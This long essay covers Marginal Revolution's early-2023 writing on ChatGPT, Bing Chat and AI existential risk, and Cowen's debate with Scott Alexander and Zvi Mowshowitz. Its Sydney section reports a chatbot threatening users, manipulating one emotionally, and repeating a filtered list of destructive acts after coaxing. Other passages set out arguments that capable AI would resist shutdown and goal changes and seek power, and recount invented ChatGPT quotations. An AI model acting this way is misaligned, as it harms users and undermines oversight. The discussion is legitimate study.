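# Marginal Revolution on ChatGPT, Bing and AI existential risk, January to March 2023

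## What the blog published on ChatGPT and Bing Chat

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University, have written since 2003. Most entries are short, such as an excerpt from a new paper or one of Cowen's Bloomberg columns, a restaurant tip, or a daily list of "assorted links". Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* ranks it as a leading blog in its field. They also wrote a textbook, *Modern Principles*, and run a free teaching site whose practice exercises passed a million uses in February 2023, according to Marginal Revolution (2023). Some readers are very attached to the blog. In an anniversary conversation excerpted there, Cowen recalled a Texas couple who had legally married on the site.

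OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that replies to questions and requests in ordinary language, in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Training gradually adjusts the program's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions on billions of words from books, articles and websites. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Humanity*, an episode of the Bloomberg podcast "Crash Course" (O'Brien, 2023), the technology columnist Parmy Olson attributed much of the recent progress to the increased size of the models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3, the basis of ChatGPT, had 175 billion a year later. Cowen and Tabarrok call all such programs "GPTs".

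In February 2023 Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, launched Bing Chat, which built a language model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list. In *Bing* (Willison, 2023), the programmer Simon Willison described a chatbot that could search the web and summarise what it found, and could also write poems and jokes as ChatGPT did.

ChatGPT and Bing Chat renewed an older argument about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who fear this from AI are mostly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system about as capable as people at most mental work, and any more powerful systems that follow. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers or users intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, connected alignment to existential risk in *AI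 #1* in February 2023. He argued that a capable enough system, whatever its goal, would keep itself switched on, stop people from changing that goal, and gather resources and power, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. He also argued that its makers would get only one try at preventing this.

Cowen was sceptical about AI existential risk before Bing Chat appeared. In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2023), he treated the worry partly as a sociological puzzle. He wondered how effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money and time, had come to combine this worry with work against malaria.

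### Work, status and money

Many of the blog's links were about AI from the first days of 2023. One Sunday list in early January linked to a dispute over the AI critic Gary Marcus, news that a top AI conference had banned AI-written papers, and GPT tools for e-mail (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Cowen had already published his guess about who would benefit from AI in a December 2022 Marginal Revolution post, *Who gains and loses from the new AI?*

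Cowen observed that a new technology usually suits some personalities better than others. Factories favoured able-bodied men who liked physical work, and computers favoured analytical nerds. He thought the new programs would favour people who can sit down and stay focused. They work as private tutors, but are only a toy for someone who gives up halfway through a project. Factual knowledge would become less valuable, so a lawyer who has memorised a lot of case law would lose ground to one who can synthesise and persuade. ChatGPT is very good at plain bureaucratic prose, and he expected the people who write it, including corporate brochures, regulations and "second-tier journalism", to lose both money and status.

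Cowen expected the reverse at the top, where programmers and writers whom a machine cannot easily copy would get more attention, though each new generation of GPTs would leave fewer of them. Many writers give work away on the web to build an audience for their books and lectures, and he warned that they might soon be training their own competitors for free. He guessed that limited editions kept off the internet would gain in value, as would charisma, and that some people would stop competing and take up gardening. He also thought sculpture and dance might gain relative to writing.

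Cowen gave no data for these claims, and they do not all fit together. He predicted that AI would reward people who can sit patiently, but also that it would favour extroverts, who must keep showing that they are more than "a bot with a human face". Perhaps the same person can do both, but few people do.

In February 2023 Cowen turned from workers to investors in a Bloomberg column, which he excerpted on Marginal Revolution as "Why AI will not create unimaginable fortunes". He argued that one AI service, or a small number, would probably end up better than the others for most purposes. Its owner would still face rivals selling somewhat worse products for less, and he named Baidu, Google and Anthropic as companies with products on the way. He therefore compared the future leader to Salesforce, a popular seller of business software worth about $170 billion. That was far below the $1 trillion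 valuations elsewhere in technology, and less than the $271 billion valuation of AbbVie, a drug company that many readers would not know. OpenAI, privately valued at $29 billion, could still grow almost sixfold before matching Salesforce. Cowen expected most of the gain from AI to go to the workers and consumers who use it, and wrote that the AI revolution will have truly arrived when the valuations start to fall.

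All of this depends on whether competitors can enter cheaply, which two other posts that month bear on. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models that researchers could apply to use. Marginal Revolution relayed the announcement, in which Meta's team reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat the far larger GPT-3 on most tests. That is good evidence for Cowen's side. The other post was about David Rozado, a researcher who had documented left-leaning bias in ChatGPT's answers. For less than $300, he retrained an OpenAI model to give right-leaning ones and called it RightWingGPT. Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution (2023), "Told you people that this was coming." This evidence is more ambiguous, because RightWingGPT showed how cheaply one person could adapt a language model, but the underlying model still belonged to OpenAI.

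Cowen was less sure about Chinese competitors. In a post from around the start of February, he asked which texts a Chinese company could safely train on. Censorship used to be easier, he wrote, because the authorities could leave old books mostly neglected in a library and police only the flow of news. But a language model uses the whole stock of old texts to produce new sentences.

In the December post the rewards go to a shrinking elite, while in the February column "everyone will be wealthier". Both forecasts could come true, because the post describes an elite among writers and programmers, while the column is about how companies and their customers divide the gains. Cowen had become hopeful about the economy as a whole. For years he had written about the Great Stagnation, his name for the slowdown in Western productivity that began in 1973. In remarks excerpted on Marginal Revolution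 (2023) around 11 February, he listed ChatGPT, mRNA vaccines and green energy among the reasons to think it was probably ending.

### Sydney

Bing Chat's first weeks in public went badly. Willison noted on 15 February that Microsoft's own demonstration had been full of errors, and by then users were posting much odder responses from the chatbot. Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot, came to refer to the hostile or lovelorn persona that some users met.

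Mowshowitz collected several users' exchanges with the chatbot. Marvin von Hagen had published its confidential instructions, and when he later talked to it, it described him as a potential threat and said its rules were "more important than not harming you". When another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot argued that the year was still 2022, then scolded the user for not having been a good user. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded a threat that appeared on his screen and then vanished.

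The conversation that made the news was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, whose paper printed the whole transcript. Roose asked what the chatbot's "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung, would be like. It listed destructive acts such as hacking and spreading propaganda, but a safety filter deleted the list. After some coaxing, it produced the list again as a hypothetical. Later it declared that it loved him. When Roose answered that he was married, it repeatedly replied that he was not happily married.

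Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day. In Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), John Gruber repeated a friend's joke about shipping a product and telling people not to use it much. Gruber saw no sign that the strange chats had done any harm.

The explanation Mowshowitz found most likely for the difference between Bing Chat and ChatGPT came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT at length using people's ratings of its answers, which shifted it towards the answers they preferred. Gwern guessed that Microsoft, racing to beat Google, had skipped this step and briefly trained a newer model on sample dialogues instead. Such a model can continue almost any kind of conversation in character, so if a user steers it towards a scene with an angry machine, it will write the angry machine's lines.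 The chatbot also read the web, so every news story about Sydney became material for its later replies. This was speculation from outside Microsoft, and Mowshowitz presented it as such.

Cowen first commented around 15 February, in a post called "From Bing to Sydney". The post is mostly excerpts from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had spent hours with the chatbot and called it the most mind-blowing computer experience of his life. Cowen sounded fascinated and raised no alarm, adding only that the Romantic idea of the "daemon" had "truly been brought to life".

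On the podcast on 7 March, O'Brien asked Cowen whether the hostility came from bad questions or from something in the program. Cowen called the exchanges "an example of AI alignment, not a problem". He said reporters had wanted a viral story full of emotion and had kept asking until the program gave them one. He said he could, with similar skill, get the same program to explain floating exchange rates. He compared the program to a mirror, and complaining about the results to banning the mirror.

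That reading fits much of the Roose transcript, since Roose did ask for a shadow self, and it fits Thompson's conversation, since he had asked the chatbot to invent its own opposite. It does not fit the exchange with the person looking for *Avatar* showtimes, or the end of the Roose transcript, where the chatbot kept declaring its love after he had turned it down. It also uses only half of the usual meaning of alignment, because a system can do what its users ask without doing what its makers intended. Microsoft plainly did not intend this behaviour, since it cut conversations to five messages. Olson, on the same programme, agreed that users had done a good deal of prodding, but she concluded from this that developers cannot predict what such a system will do until the public has it.

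Neither Cowen nor the chatbot's more careful critics thought the threats expressed real wishes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that a program can print a sentence about killing somebody without any plan to do so. A day or so before the Sydney post, Cowen traced his doubts about AGI risk to his early training in Austrian economics, a school that centres on the individual's subjective point of view. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that he did not expect AI ever to acquire an inner voice of that kind and saw no sign of progress towards consciousness. This was one reason he did not expect a powerful AI to "wake up one morning" and kill everyone. He did worry about alignment, in the way he worried about car brakes on a slippery road. He would put an AI in charge of a swarm of military drones but not of nuclear weapons.

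The weak point in this argument is the step from consciousness to danger. On Mowshowitz's account, a dangerous system needs a goal and the ability to plan, but it need not be conscious. Cowen did have other grounds for his view. In the second week of February he recommended an essay by the commentator Richard Hanania, who argued that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems because they are either too easy or too hard. Cowen largely agreed, and remarked in passing on Marginal Revolution (2023) that he did not think AGI would happen. A week later he linked to a paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who had found that language models above a certain size can avoid harmful answers if instructed to. He asked whether, if AI really could become super-powerful, the good it might do would not far outweigh the chance of an evil one.

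### A tool for economists

Most of what Cowen wrote about ChatGPT that winter was practical. His Bloomberg column "How should you talk to ChatGPT? A User's Guide", excerpted on Marginal Revolution around 9 February, advises users to make their questions specific and likens the skill to training a dog. Cowen wrote that asking ChatGPT what Marxism is will get an answer no better than Wikipedia's. The answers improve if the user asks about the important developments in French Marxism in the second half of the nineteenth century, then about the particular thinkers ChatGPT names, then about how they differed from the Germans. According to the column, comparisons work especially well, and so does naming a thinker whose ideas the answer should draw on, such as Milton Friedman for a question about the costs of inflation.

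He followed his own advice. He told O'Brien that after writing a column on land taxes, he asked ChatGPT for the main arguments on each side to check whether he had missed any. He used none of its text. He also required his students at George Mason to write one of their three papers with a language model, and he found the first to come in "remarkably good". He guessed that such programs would do half of all coding within two years.

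Cowen recommended a working paper by the economist Anton Korinek that describes 25 uses of language models in economic research, from generating ideas to mathematical derivations. Marginal Revolution excerpted it in mid-February. In March, Cowen and Tabarrok released their own paper, *How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT*, which Tabarrok introduced on the blog. Most of it is examples and tips for getting a GPT to answer economics questions, solve particular models, write exams, help with research and improve prose. Its central advice is that these programs differ from older software and that people have to learn a new way of dealing with them.

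To explain the difference, the two economists first argued that a GPT is not a chat interface to the internet. ChatGPT could not search the web at all at the time, and although Bing Chat could, searching is not its basic method. Training uses text to set a model's billions of parameters, and afterwards the model contains only those parameters, not a database of the text. This is why a GPT could run, slowly, on a powerful home computer, which could never store the internet, and why it can respond to questions that nobody has asked before. Cowen and Tabarrok asked ChatGPT how Fred Flintstone, the cartoon caveman, resembles Hamlet. After some hedging, it suggested that both struggle with their sense of purpose, with Hamlet doubting his ability to avenge his father and Fred his ability to provide for his family. The economists thought this "not a bad answer for a silly question", and as far as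 they could tell it existed nowhere online.

Cowen and Tabarrok also objected to calling a GPT an autocomplete. A GPT does predict the next word, offering "Banner" after "the Star-Spangled". But an ordinary autocomplete guesses from what people have typed before, whereas a GPT behaves as if it has some grasp of what words mean. It relates king and queen to man and woman, and it treats a car as something that can be fast and red but not fast and slow. That lets it complete sentences that nobody has ever written. They thought it likely that GPTs build internal models of their subject matter to help them predict, and cited research from that year in support. They qualified the word "understanding" with "as if". The Flintstone answer doesn't show how much a GPT really understands, but it does make simple lookup an unlikely explanation.

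Cowen applied the advice about voices most extensively to Jonathan Swift, who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*. He was writing a research paper on Swift and told O'Brien that ChatGPT summarised Swift's pamphlets amazingly well. In March he asked Marginal Revolution readers what to ask Jonathan "G.P.T." Swift, then recorded a full episode of his interview podcast with ChatGPT playing Swift. Economist Writing Every Day's *GPT showing off on Conversations with Tyler* (2023) presents the episode as Cowen's way of getting people to see the technology's potential. A January post on the same blog, about ChatGPT's tendency to cite economics papers that do not exist, had drawn some of the blog's heaviest traffic of the year.

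### The Francis Bacon quotations

Invented papers have the same cause as the Flintstone answer. A program that composes its replies without consulting documents will invent a quotation or reference as fluently as it writes anything else. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement, quotation or source that a language model invents and presents as fact. At the end of February 2023, a post full of hallucinations appeared on Marginal Revolution under Cowen's name.

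The post "Who was the most important critic of the printing press in the 17th century?" named Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman. According to the passages preserved in New Savanna's *ChatGPT on printing, arithmetic, the clockwork universe, and the steam engine* (2023), Bacon objected to print because of its effect on the quality and authority of knowledge. The post listed four objections and supported them with long quotations from *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), cited by chapter and section number.

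Readers in the blog's comment section were the first to suspect ChatGPT. Mathew Ingram, a technology journalist, had linked to the post in his newsletter on 28 February, and he corrected himself a day later in *A note about Francis Bacon, and the ChatGPT engine* (Ingram, 2023). He could find the main quotation only on Cowen's blog. The words "please say more" appeared in the middle of one sentence, where they make no sense and look like a user's instruction to a chatbot to keep going. Ingram could not find the opinion in Bacon's writing either. Bacon did write that printing, gunpowder and the magnet had changed the face of the world.

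Maria Bustillos then checked the quotations against a scan of the real book and confirmed that they were fake. She reported this on 17 March in Bustillos (2023), *Just Because ChatBots Can't Think Doesn't Mean They Can't Lie*. When she asked ChatGPT about Bacon, it produced more false quotations and chapter titles. By then the error had spread. A Google search for seventeenth-century criticism of the printing press led her to Cowen's post. Chuck Dinerstein, a physician who writes for the American Council on Science and Health, had recommended the post to his readers on 9 March and included the quotation. After a reader alerted him, he apologised in Dinerstein (2023), *I Have Spread a Lie*.

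The quotations are false. The stray instruction, Bustillos's experiment and Cowen's known enthusiasm for ChatGPT strongly suggest that the program had a part in them, but nobody has shown who typed the request or what Cowen meant by publishing the result. Ingram allowed that it might be an elaborate satire on fears about AI. New Savanna went further and assumed that Cowen had been waiting for his commenters to catch him. Jokes of that kind are usually revealed eventually, but Cowen never revealed one. He did not answer the questions that Bustillos emailed him before her article went to press, and he removed the post without explanation. A copy survives in the Internet Archive. Dinerstein, who had admired Cowen, wrote that an apology was in order and that he would take Cowen's future posts with "a much larger grain of salt".

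In 2025, David Barry, who blogs as pappubahry, made a similar accusation, that Cowen had repeated a hallucination about the chess player Berthold Lasker, because Cowen's post linked only to ChatGPT. Barry withdrew the charge in *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'* after finding a close match for the claim in a printed biography that Cowen had pointed him to. He maintained that the linked ChatGPT text was full of errors and non-existent references.

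## Cowen's argument for going ahead

On 27 March 2023, Cowen argued for pressing on with AI in a short essay, Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He returned to the printing press, which he had discussed four weeks earlier in the post with the invented Bacon quotations, but this time as part of a serious argument. The Free Press, an online publication that Bari Weiss edits, reprinted the essay on 4 May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Weiss called it the best essay she had read on the subject. That week Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had quit Google and warned against scaling such systems up before people know whether they can control them. Weiss took Cowen's point to be that nobody can stop the technology. He did think so, but he also wanted to persuade people to go ahead with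 it.

### From stasis to the plunge

Cowen began with two conditions that had held for his whole life. America dominated much of the world, which kept most Americans physically safe, and no truly radical technological change took place. He thought living Americans had known nothing else, apart from those who remember the Second World War or fought in Korea or Vietnam. He expected AI to end the second condition and thought events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end the first. People would then live in what he called "moving" history, and hardly anyone was ready for it. He dismissed as "copes" nearly all the reactions to AI that he saw, including those of "extreme pessimists" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AGI would probably kill everyone.

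The economics writer Noah Smith praised the essay the next day but rejected this premise, writing in a tweet that radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade (Smith, 2023). If Smith is right, people have had more experience with such change than Cowen allowed. The rest of Cowen's argument can still hold, because it requires only that AI's effects be large and hard to foresee.

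Cowen used history to support the claim about foresight. He wrote that when people began using fire, the printing press and fossil fuels, nobody had much idea what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggested it may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He would still take it "in a heartbeat". The comparison supports two claims, that people could not predict the results and that they were right to proceed anyway. The first could easily be true of a technology without the second being true.

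Cowen called his stance "radical agnosticism". He argued that since nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI, every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AGI wipes out humanity. He therefore declined to debate the pessimists on their own terms. He also offered a reason to distrust long arguments about doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything ends and very hard to tell one in which billions of people adapt and their institutions hold together. A critic in 1450 could have imagined printed heresies setting Europe on fire much more easily than modern chemistry. So someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will grow more pessimistic the longer he continues, whether or not the danger is real.

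That is a good reason to discount a pessimist's confidence, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be, since some disasters are both easy to describe and likely.

Cowen wrote that at some point "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull you away from such worries. He did not explain the names. The Austrian School economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can gather it, and that order emerges as those people adjust to one another. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history depends on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance. On this view, if someone cannot see how a world with powerful AI would work, that is only weak evidence that it won't.

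Cowen shares Hayek and Popper's distrust of sweeping government plans. On the EconTalk podcast in May 2023, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI were too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. But Popper preferred small reforms because people can undo them if they go wrong, and plunging ahead with AI would be hard to undo.

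Cowen then took up the obvious objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the old stasis is ending anyway, "probably pretty soon", so the only question left is whether people "get something for our trouble". A society that does nothing will still be thrown back into moving history, and may gain nothing from it.

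Cowen thought more freely available intelligence could bring immense benefits and help against other existential risks. It might also extend American hegemony "just a bit more", since American companies led the field. If America waited, the world might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of an international agreement, because governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He also asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and whether such a society might perish with or without AI. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" and added that we already had.

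### What he granted

Cowen expected AI to upset most people's lives, especially those of the "chattering classes". He accepted that the total harm would be high, though he thought the good would considerably outweigh it. He also supported constructive work on alignment, which he compared to improving any other technology, and said he had funded some through Emergent Ventures.

Cowen started Emergent Ventures in 2018 to fund people whose projects are too odd or too small for other funders, and he makes the final decisions on grants. According to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*, he added a special fund in April 2022 to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies. He did not list his alignment grants in the essay. One grant from that period went to Zvi Mowshowitz, who later criticised the essay. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, eighteenth cohort* (2022) lists him first,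 with money to develop his career as an "idea generator and public intellectual".

Cowen had been more critical of alignment three months before the essay, in his online St Andrews talk of 15 December 2022, *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (CEPPA, 2022). He said that even if alignment succeeded for 97 per cent of AI systems, which would be a phenomenal result, the other 3 per cent could still reproduce and take over. He also suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do.

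Cowen had already made the argument about China in the talk. He said he could see the case for stopping AI if somebody had a magic wand that worked on the whole world. Since nobody does, he thought the real question was whether the United States or China would come first, and he wanted the United States to go "full steam ahead". He also ranked nuclear war above AGI as a danger. In March he added that nobody should take any particular forecast about AGI very seriously, although in December he had described a specific disaster and explained why it would be hard to prevent.

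### Growth when the future is unknowable

Cowen's agnosticism goes back to his earlier philosophical work. He spent about twenty years on *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a book about what people owe the future. In a 2019 summary for Cato Unbound, an online debate forum, he reduced the book to two commitments, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He argued that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, and that small differences in growth compound. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have had Mexico's standard of living by the end. Cowen does not give people's well-being less weight merely because they live later, so growth matters enormously over the long run.

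Choosing actions by their long-run results is difficult because even trivial acts can have large, unpredictable effects. Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's journeys, and eventually which children they conceive, one of whom may be another Hitler. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, a 2006 philosophy paper, Cowen argued that this uncertainty does not make it pointless to judge actions by their consequences, as long as the stakes are large.

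One of his examples is a bioterror attack that gives a million children smallpox. Doctors have two experimental remedies and only a slight reason to think one will cure more children, but they should still use that one. Nobody knows what the survivors and their descendants will do, but the distant future is equally unknowable whichever remedy the doctors choose, so this uncertainty is no reason to hold back. Large, definite benefits outweigh what Cowen called the "froth" of long-run uncertainty. In the book, growth is the benefit large enough to do this.

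This reasoning gives the essay its best support when applied to AI. The near-term benefits are fairly definite and the far future is unpredictable with or without AI, so people should take the benefits. But the 2006 paper also includes a counterexample, a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Cowen thought people should obviously stop the bomber, even though they cannot know what the next few centuries would look like in either case. Large harms, like large benefits, can matter enough to guide a decision despite uncertainty about the long run. He also held that even "a slight idea" about a major consequence should count in a decision.

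So it matters whether anyone has even a slight reason to think that building AGI quickly makes catastrophe more likely. Mowshowitz means to provide one when he argues that almost any goal gives a capable system grounds to gather power. To dismiss that argument by the standard of his own paper, Cowen would have to show that it carries no information, not just that it is uncertain.

*Stubborn Attachments* allows for the same worry, because the growth has to be sustainable. The effective altruist Rob Wiblin pressed Cowen on this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). Cowen replied that earlier drafts had contained much more on existential risk, which he cut because other books covered it. He also conceded that if civilisation is likely to end soon, maximising growth is no longer the right rule. Someone who fears that AGI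 will end civilisation within decades can therefore accept everything in the book and still oppose going ahead.

Wiblin also asked about using genetic engineering to redesign human personalities. Cowen said that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He thought civilisation was on an acceptable path, so an unpredictable event possibly bigger than nuclear weapons was more reason for worry than for cheering. Here he treated ignorance of the future as a reason for caution, whereas in 2023 he combined it with a call to jump in. The difference is mostly that by 2023 he believed the acceptable path was about to end whatever anyone did.

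### How much depends on the agnosticism

Cowen's case against a halt in the United States hardly depends on agnosticism about the risk. It relies on the claims that other countries will build AI anyway, that the benefits are large and that no agreement is possible. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could accept these claims and still want America to stay ahead, if a Chinese lead looked no safer. Cowen reasoned this way at St Andrews, where he left the case for a worldwide stop unanswered and still favoured going ahead.

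Cowen's advice not to be much impressed by AGI risk depends entirely on the claim that all specific scenarios are unlikely, which Scott Alexander attacks in his reply. The benefits of AI and the rivalry with China may be reasons to accept a danger, but they do not make it smaller. Cowen put his view more modestly in a later interview with The Point, excerpted in Book Haven's *I've never been convinced that AI will rise up*. Being unconvinced that AI will destroy the world does not require believing that nobody could have good grounds to expect it.

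Cowen's call to take the plunge depends on both parts of his argument. Even if standing still is impossible, there are many ways to go ahead. A company with a year's lead could spend some months of it on safety tests, or a government could require such tests. The value of such a delay depends on how dangerous the technology is, and Cowen's only reason for treating the danger as small is that nobody can foresee it.

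Cowen's claim that stasis is ending "anyway" also depends on AI, because the stasis is partly an absence of radical technological change, and AI is the main thing ending that. If governments could agree to hold AI back, such change might be delayed a good deal longer, unless biomedicine brought it first. Cowen has to assume that they cannot agree, so much of his case for going ahead rests on a political forecast that he covers in two sentences.

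### Can an agnostic make forecasts?

Cowen also forecast in the essay that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, that the chattering classes would suffer most and that American leadership would last a little longer. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, read the essay the next day as a call for humility from anyone making broad judgements about whether these developments are good or bad.

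Cowen's answer, given in a parenthesis, was that "we can do the short term, albeit imperfectly". Most of his predictions were short-term, including those about the disruption of office work and the American lead. His prediction that governments would not agree on AI in the next few years was also a short-term political judgement, one a cautious person could make in 2023. It does not follow that they never will agree. In 2018 he had told Wiblin that there was already a great deal of international cooperation on nuclear weapons, including over loose weapons when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

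The forecast that good will outweigh bad is harder to defend. It has to cover the whole course of the technology, since early benefits would not make up for extinction later. The printing press, Cowen's own comparison, took centuries to have its full effects. He has taken a long view elsewhere too. At St Andrews he argued that even a tiny yearly chance of nuclear war adds up, so that a major one is quite likely within a thousand years. In March 2026 he published a monograph on the history and future of economics, whose last chapter, according to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), is called "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?"

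A better defence comes from the 2006 paper, where Cowen compared political opinions to bets on a slightly crooked roulette wheel. If the wheel favours the number two, you should bet on two, even though you will probably lose. An agnostic can likewise favour a forecast while accepting that it is probably wrong, and "the good will outweigh the bad" may be the best forecast available. But pessimists can defend their forecasts in the same way, so Cowen would have to compare their reasons with his own, a debate he had declined to join.

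Cowen's exception for the short term also makes his argument depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is many decades away, nobody can say much about it, and his agnosticism looks sensible. If it is only a few years away, some of its dangers fall within the period he thought people could predict.

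## The replies of Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who collected the Sydney exchanges, had received one of Cowen's grants. Both belong to the rationalist community, a loose movement that tries to reason more accurately and grew around the online forum LessWrong. Its members worked out much of the case for AI risk there, and Cowen made fun of their nine-part arguments in his essay. Both men replied to it within three days. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post dated 30 March, links to the two replies and to an answer from Cowen.

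### Alexander and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a fallacy that he thought Cowen had committed: saying that nobody can predict anything about a situation, then concluding that it will be fine. The conclusion doesn't follow, because total ignorance is as bad a reason to expect safety as to expect disaster. Alexander wrote that people had reasoned this way for years about when AGI would arrive. Then AI advanced faster than most of them expected, and he thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, "sort of qualifies" as an AGI.

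Alexander objected to Cowen's reasoning. He too thought that humanity would probably survive, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He wrote that he would still call Cowen's argument a bad one even if AI became the best thing that ever happened. He would normally have answered the best version of Cowen's case, but he had trouble working out what that was, so he tried three possibilities.

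One possibility was an appeal to base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Nothing has wiped out humanity so far, so perhaps people should assume that AI won't either unless someone produces a strong argument that it will. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero.

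Alexander asked his readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, but few people would conclude that it was safe to ignore. AI more capable than people is also new, so the estimated risk depends on what one compares it with. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none has killed everyone, so treating AI as another invention suggests a risk near 0 per cent. Alexander also counted about a dozen cases among humanity's ancestors in which a more intelligent species succeeded another. He said that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent if AI is a successor species. Rationalists call this "reference class tennis". Alexander argued that Cowen would need a reason to prefer one class to the other, and had given none.

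Both counts have problems. A record of no extinctions in a hundred inventions doesn't make the risk zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally, which here gives 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. Also, only survivors can count, so they would find no extinctions however dangerous inventions were. As for the successor species, *Australopithecus* did not design *Homo habilis* or choose its traits, whereas people do choose how to train an AI. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten also doubted that the cleverer species always wins, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily destroy all the mice around them.

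Alexander could accept all this, because he offered the second count only to show that the first was not the obvious choice. But that doesn't make the two equally good. In *Contra Hanson on AI risk*, an exchange about the economist Robin Hanson's views, someone defending estimates from historical trends complained that the other side offered no better basis, only an appeal to uncertainty. The same challenge is fair to Alexander, because he did not explain in his reply where his 33 per cent came from.

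Alexander then considered whether Cowen was relying on the number of possible futures. If there are a hundred and extinction is only one of them, perhaps its chance is 1 per cent. This reading is closest to what Cowen wrote, that AI risk is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Alexander returned to the starship, whose aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want some uranium, or might have died long ago. With enough imagination he could list more than two hundred outcomes and push the chance that the aliens kill everyone below 0.5 per cent, without learning anything about them.

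The same method can also give a higher probability of extinction. Someone who lists only two outcomes, extinction and survival, and gives them equal shares gets 50 per cent. Someone who keeps the 99 ways to survive but splits extinction into 50 ways to die gets 50 out of 149, or about 34 per cent. These people all know equally little about the aliens, and their answers differ only because their lists do. Equal shares make sense for a die because its faces are alike, but there is no similar reason to think "the aliens are scientists" is exactly as likely as "the aliens kill everyone".

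This is also a problem for Alexander's rule that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose the statements are that AI kills everyone, that it makes everyone rich and that it changes very little. At most one can be true, but the rule gives them a total probability of 150 per cent. The rule works better as a challenge to Cowen, because anyone who gives extinction a low probability is claiming to know something about it and should explain what they know.

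The last possibility was that Cowen thought a risk should be treated as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to early 2020. By his account, nobody had studied whether the new coronavirus spread between people, so doctors said there was "no evidence" that it did and then resisted precautions. Without proof either way, he wrote, people have to make their best guess. Of the possible readings of Cowen, this one is the least plausible, because he never asked for proof and allowed that AI might kill everyone.

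Alexander finished by asking Cowen to put a number on the risk. Alexander gave his own estimate and cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Alexander suspected that the phrase was useful because it sounded open-minded while implying that people need not worry.

Cowen might answer that nobody can honestly give a number. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are not. A contributor to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a LessWrong discussion, read Cowen's essay as mainly a claim that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of Knightian uncertainty. None of Alexander's three versions captures that claim. On this reading, Cowen was describing an attitude that has served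 society well and didn't need to estimate the odds.

That is a better argument than the fallacy, but it doesn't remove the need for rough odds. Cowen cheerfully recommended taking the plunge, so presumably he thinks the risk of extinction is below 90 per cent, even if he can't say by how much. He has since made a similar demand of people who worry about AI risk. According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Cowen has been challenging them to make predictions that someone could invest in.

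### Mowshowitz and the default outcome

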